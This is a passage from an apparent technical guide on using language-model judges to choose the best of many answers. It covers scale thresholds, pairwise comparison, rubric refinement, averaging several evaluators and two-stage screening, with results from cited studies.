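A developer without enough data to fit a statistical model of the items can look for items that the leading AI models, taken together, pass about half the time. Choosing items because one contender failed them would unfairly lower that contender's score. The developer should instead choose items using results from all the contenders or from earlier models, and use fresh runs for the final comparison.

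### Where a judge's scale discriminates

The same theory applies to ratings. A judge using a five-point scale has four thresholds, one between each pair of adjacent scores. Each is the level of quality above which the judge will more likely than not give at least the higher score. A threshold works like an item with its own difficulty, so the scale is most informative about answers near a threshold. If a tenth of answers get the top score, best-of-100 will usually end in a tie among about ten of them, however well the lower thresholds separate the weaker answers.

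Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, fitted an item response theory model to scores from seven language-model judges. They made small changes to the judges' instructions, such as typos, line breaks and synonyms, and checked whether the scores stayed consistent. They required a reliability of at least .70 and little change in measurement between versions of the instructions. No judge met both standards on every quality it rated.

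Adding scale points helped when the scale was very coarse. For three qualities of dialogue, reliability ranged from .57 to .87 across seven judges on a three-point scale, and was at least .90 for all of them on a five-point scale. A seven-point scale brought no consistent gain over five points and sometimes lowered reliability. This fits Landesberg's finding that rounding scores to 20 values does little damage, since most of the benefit of a finer scale comes from the first few points.

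These reliabilities are averages over all the answers, and any consistent preference of the judge counts as quality in them. For best-of-n, a developer should check how many answers receive the highest score. If many do, describing two or three levels of excellence in the instructions is likely to help more than adding levels at the bottom of the scale.

### Comparing good answers with each other

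A judge that gives two answers the same score may still be able to choose between them. Landesberg tested this by showing GPT-5 both answers at once for 7,000 pairs and asking which was better:

| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tied pairs | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Recovery in best-of-2 | 21.1% | 61.2% |

In 3,662 pairs, the two answers tied when scored separately, although one had the higher reference label. When GPT-5 compared the answers directly, it chose a winner in 98% of these pairs, and 78.5% of its choices were correct. Accuracy across all the pairs ranged from 66% for the smallest differences in quality to 94% for the largest. The total includes 500 easy pairs with a deliberately unhelpful answer, which raise both the 98% and the 78.5%. The reference labels may also be GPT-5's own scores.

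The advantage disappeared in a stricter test with four answers per prompt. Comparing every pair takes six calls to the judge instead of four, and each call is longer:

| Judge | Recovery from separate scores | Recovery from all six comparisons | Increase in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, 100 prompts | 26.2% | 12.3% | 2.4 times |
| GPT-5, 40 prompts | 79.8% | 68.6% | 2.1 times |

With so few prompts, either drop could be due to chance. The experiment doesn't show that comparisons are worse, but it gives no reason to pay twice as much for them. Landesberg also estimated best-of-4 recovery from the larger set of paired judgments, where comparisons raised it from 21% to 51%. Almost none of those prompts had all six comparisons, so that result is only suggestive.

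The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly, from six for four answers to 120 for 16 and 4,950 for 100. Pairwise comparison is therefore best for a handful of finalists. The developer should show judges each pair in both orders and average the results, because some judges favour whichever answer comes first.

An evaluation can break ties with less computation by using the probability a judge assigns to each possible score. If a judge gives an answer an 8 with 60% probability and a 9 with 40%, its most likely score is 8 but its average score is 8.4. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that the average was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored answers separately, using the average raised its accuracy on one benchmark from 84% to 88%.

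Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first often reduced this benefit, because the judge then put nearly all the probability on one score. Comparing answers directly was even more accurate for GPT-4o, at 90.5%, but smaller judges often did better when they scored answers separately. The method works only if the provider reveals the probabilities.

### Rubrics that separate excellent answers from good ones

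A rubric breaks quality into yes-or-no criteria with weights, and an answer's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets. Good answers often meet all the obvious criteria and tie. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, developed a way to add criteria that separate such answers:

1. A language model writes an initial rubric for the prompt.
2. A second model scores a pool of strong answers with it, and the two highest-scoring answers go back to the first model.
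3. The first model looks for differences in quality between them and turns these into new or sharper criteria.
4. The process repeats with the revised rubric.

In one medical example, two very good answers tied until the rubric required an answer to mention that the patient needed urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one did. The instructions for the initial rubric suggest that an answer should fail about half the criteria, the rate at which an item is most informative.

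Zhang and colleagues then checked how often each rubric agreed with a reference judge about which of two answers was better:

| Rubric | Pairs of stronger answers | Pairs of weaker answers |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Refined on one good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| Refined on one excellent pair | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Refined on four excellent pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% |

Refining the rubric on one excellent pair helped mainly with the stronger answers, where the initial rubric was weakest. Even then, the best rubric chose correctly between two strong answers only 49.2% of the time. That figure counts ties as wrong, so it doesn't mean the rubric did worse than a coin flip.

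Better rubrics also led to better training. On health questions, a model trained with the initial rubrics beat a reference model 21.7% of the time, while a model trained with rubrics refined on four pairs of varied, excellent responses beat it 34.4% of the time. With the refined rubrics, training could continue longer before quality fell. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons, so part of the gain may reflect its own preferences. The score on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by experts, rose less, from .30 to .35.

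Writing a rubric for every prompt takes effort, and a model that trains against explicit criteria may learn to satisfy them superficially. Rubrics are most attractive where experts can say what distinguishes an excellent answer, as in medicine or finance. For qualities that are hard to put into words, such as good style, comparing answers directly is probably better.

### More readings or another evaluator

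Another way to improve an evaluation is to average several scores for each answer. If k scores each have a validity of r and any two of them correlate c, the average has this validity:

combined validity = r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)c))

For repeated readings by one judge, c is the judge's reliability. Suppose a judge has a validity of .50 and a reliability of .60. Averaging four readings raises reliability to .86 and validity to .60. More readings can't raise validity above .65, because averaging removes only random noise. For a judge with the same initial validity and a reliability of .90, the limit is .53.

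A second judge can do more if it makes different mistakes. The table gives the combined validity when each score has a validity of .50:

| Correlation between any two scores | Average of two | Average of four |
|---|---|---|
| .90 | .51 | .52 |
| .60 | .56 | .60 |
| .30 | .62 | .73 |

If two judges each have a validity of .50 and correlate .30 with each other, their average score has a validity of .62. That is higher than the validity of four averaged readings by one such judge with a reliability of .60. Compared with a single reading by one judge, averaging the two judges raises the predicted gain from best-of-100 from 1.25 to 1.56 standard deviations. The judges' errors must be nearly independent, because their scores would correlate .25 even if they had nothing in common except their ability to detect quality.

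The close agreement in *What Users Leave Unsaid* suggests that language-model judges may be far from independent. Pairing a judge with an evaluator that runs the code or checks the citations is probably better than pairing it with a second model that reads the same text.

Research on hiring gives some idea of what combining measures can achieve. Sackett and colleagues examined every combination of five common hiring methods, including each method alone, and found an average validity of .47, higher than that of any single method.

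Before averaging, the developer should rescale the scores so that the evaluator with the widest spread doesn't dominate. Equal weights work well when the evaluators have similar validity. If one of two evaluators has a validity of .50, the other has a validity of .20, and their scores correlate .30, an equally weighted average has a validity of only .43, lower than that of the better evaluator alone. The best possible weights would raise it only to .503, so the weaker evaluator isn't worth including.

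Extra readings also help more with some answers than with others. Landesberg simulated a rule that scores every answer once and then, unless one has a clear lead, scores only the top two again. The rule picked the best of four answers 51.0% of the time, using 7.7 calls per prompt. Scoring every answer five times took 20 calls and picked the best 51.4% of the time, compared with 48.4% for scoring each answer once.

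### Selecting in stages

The same idea works with two evaluators. One that takes few resources to run removes most of the candidates, and a more accurate one that takes more resources chooses among the rest.

Suppose a developer has 100 answers to a prompt. A screening judge costs 1 cent per answer and has a validity of .50. A final evaluator, perhaps a larger model that checks sources, costs 20 cents per answer and has a validity of .70. The two make independent errors, so they correlate .35, and all the scores are normally distributed. Leaving out the cost of generating the answers, the developer can expect these results:

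| Method | Cost | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Screening judge alone, 100 answers | $1 | 1.25 |
| Final evaluator alone, 10 random answers | $2 | 1.08 |
| Screening judge, then final evaluator on the top 10 | $3 | 1.77 |
| Final evaluator alone, 100 answers | $20 | 1.76 |
| Both on all 100 answers, with the best weights | $21 | 1.88 |

Selecting in two stages gains as much as using the final evaluator on every answer, at less than a sixth of the cost. The gain is this large because the choice draws on two sets of evidence. The exact number of answers kept for the final stage matters little, since keeping five would gain 1.69 and keeping 20 would gain 1.80.

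With a validity of .50, the first-stage screening judge discards the best of the 100 answers about half the time. The gain is still large because several of the remaining answers are usually good.

A second stage also protects against faults in the first. In an earlier example, a judge with a validity of .50 gave its top 2% of scores to answers of average quality, which cut the best-of-100 gain from 1.25 to 0.10. If that judge instead picks ten finalists, a final evaluator without the same fault can reject the overrated ones, and the gain falls only from 1.77 to about 1.55. This protection disappears if both evaluators overrate the same feature.

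But the screening judge can't be too weak. Landesberg compared two cheap judges, using GPT-5.2 as the reference. GPT-5-mini recovered 52% of the possible gain at a seventh of the cost, while GPT-4.1-nano recovered only 2% at a thirty-fifth of the cost. A judge that is poor at choosing one winner may still choose ten reasonable finalists, so the developer should measure the finalists' average quality before rejecting the judge.

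Some prompts need the stronger final evaluator more than others. In Landesberg's data, asking the judge for a range around each score helped identify them. Using the final evaluator on the quarter of prompts with the widest ranges achieved 26% of the improvement that a perfect choice of prompts would have brought. Choosing prompts whose top two scores were close achieved 5%, hardly better than choosing at random, because almost every prompt had a tie for first place.

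### Validating the final evaluator on the survivors

The final evaluator scores only answers that the screening judge rated highly, so its validity in the full pool can be misleading. Suppose a developer is choosing between two final evaluators, each with a validity of .50 in the full pool. The first correlates .25 with the screening judge and the second .90. Among the 10% of answers that pass the screen, the first has a validity of .46, but the second has only .25 because the screening judge has already selected for most of what it can detect.

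In practice, the answers that survive screening can differ from the full pool in ways these calculations leave out. An evaluator may be valid on the full pool mostly because it spots nonsense and refusals, which the screen has already removed. The survivors also include an unusually large share of answers that the screening judge wrongly passed. If the final evaluator makes the same mistakes, an audit of ordinary answers may contain too few such cases to reveal them.

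The developer should therefore run the screen first and draw the audit sample from the answers that pass. Four passing answers from each of 300 prompts would give about the same precision as the audit described earlier. The within-prompt correlation needs no correction for range restriction, because the final evaluator chooses only among passing answers. If the developer later changes the screening judge or the share of answers it keeps, the set of passing answers will change, and the final evaluator will need a new audit.
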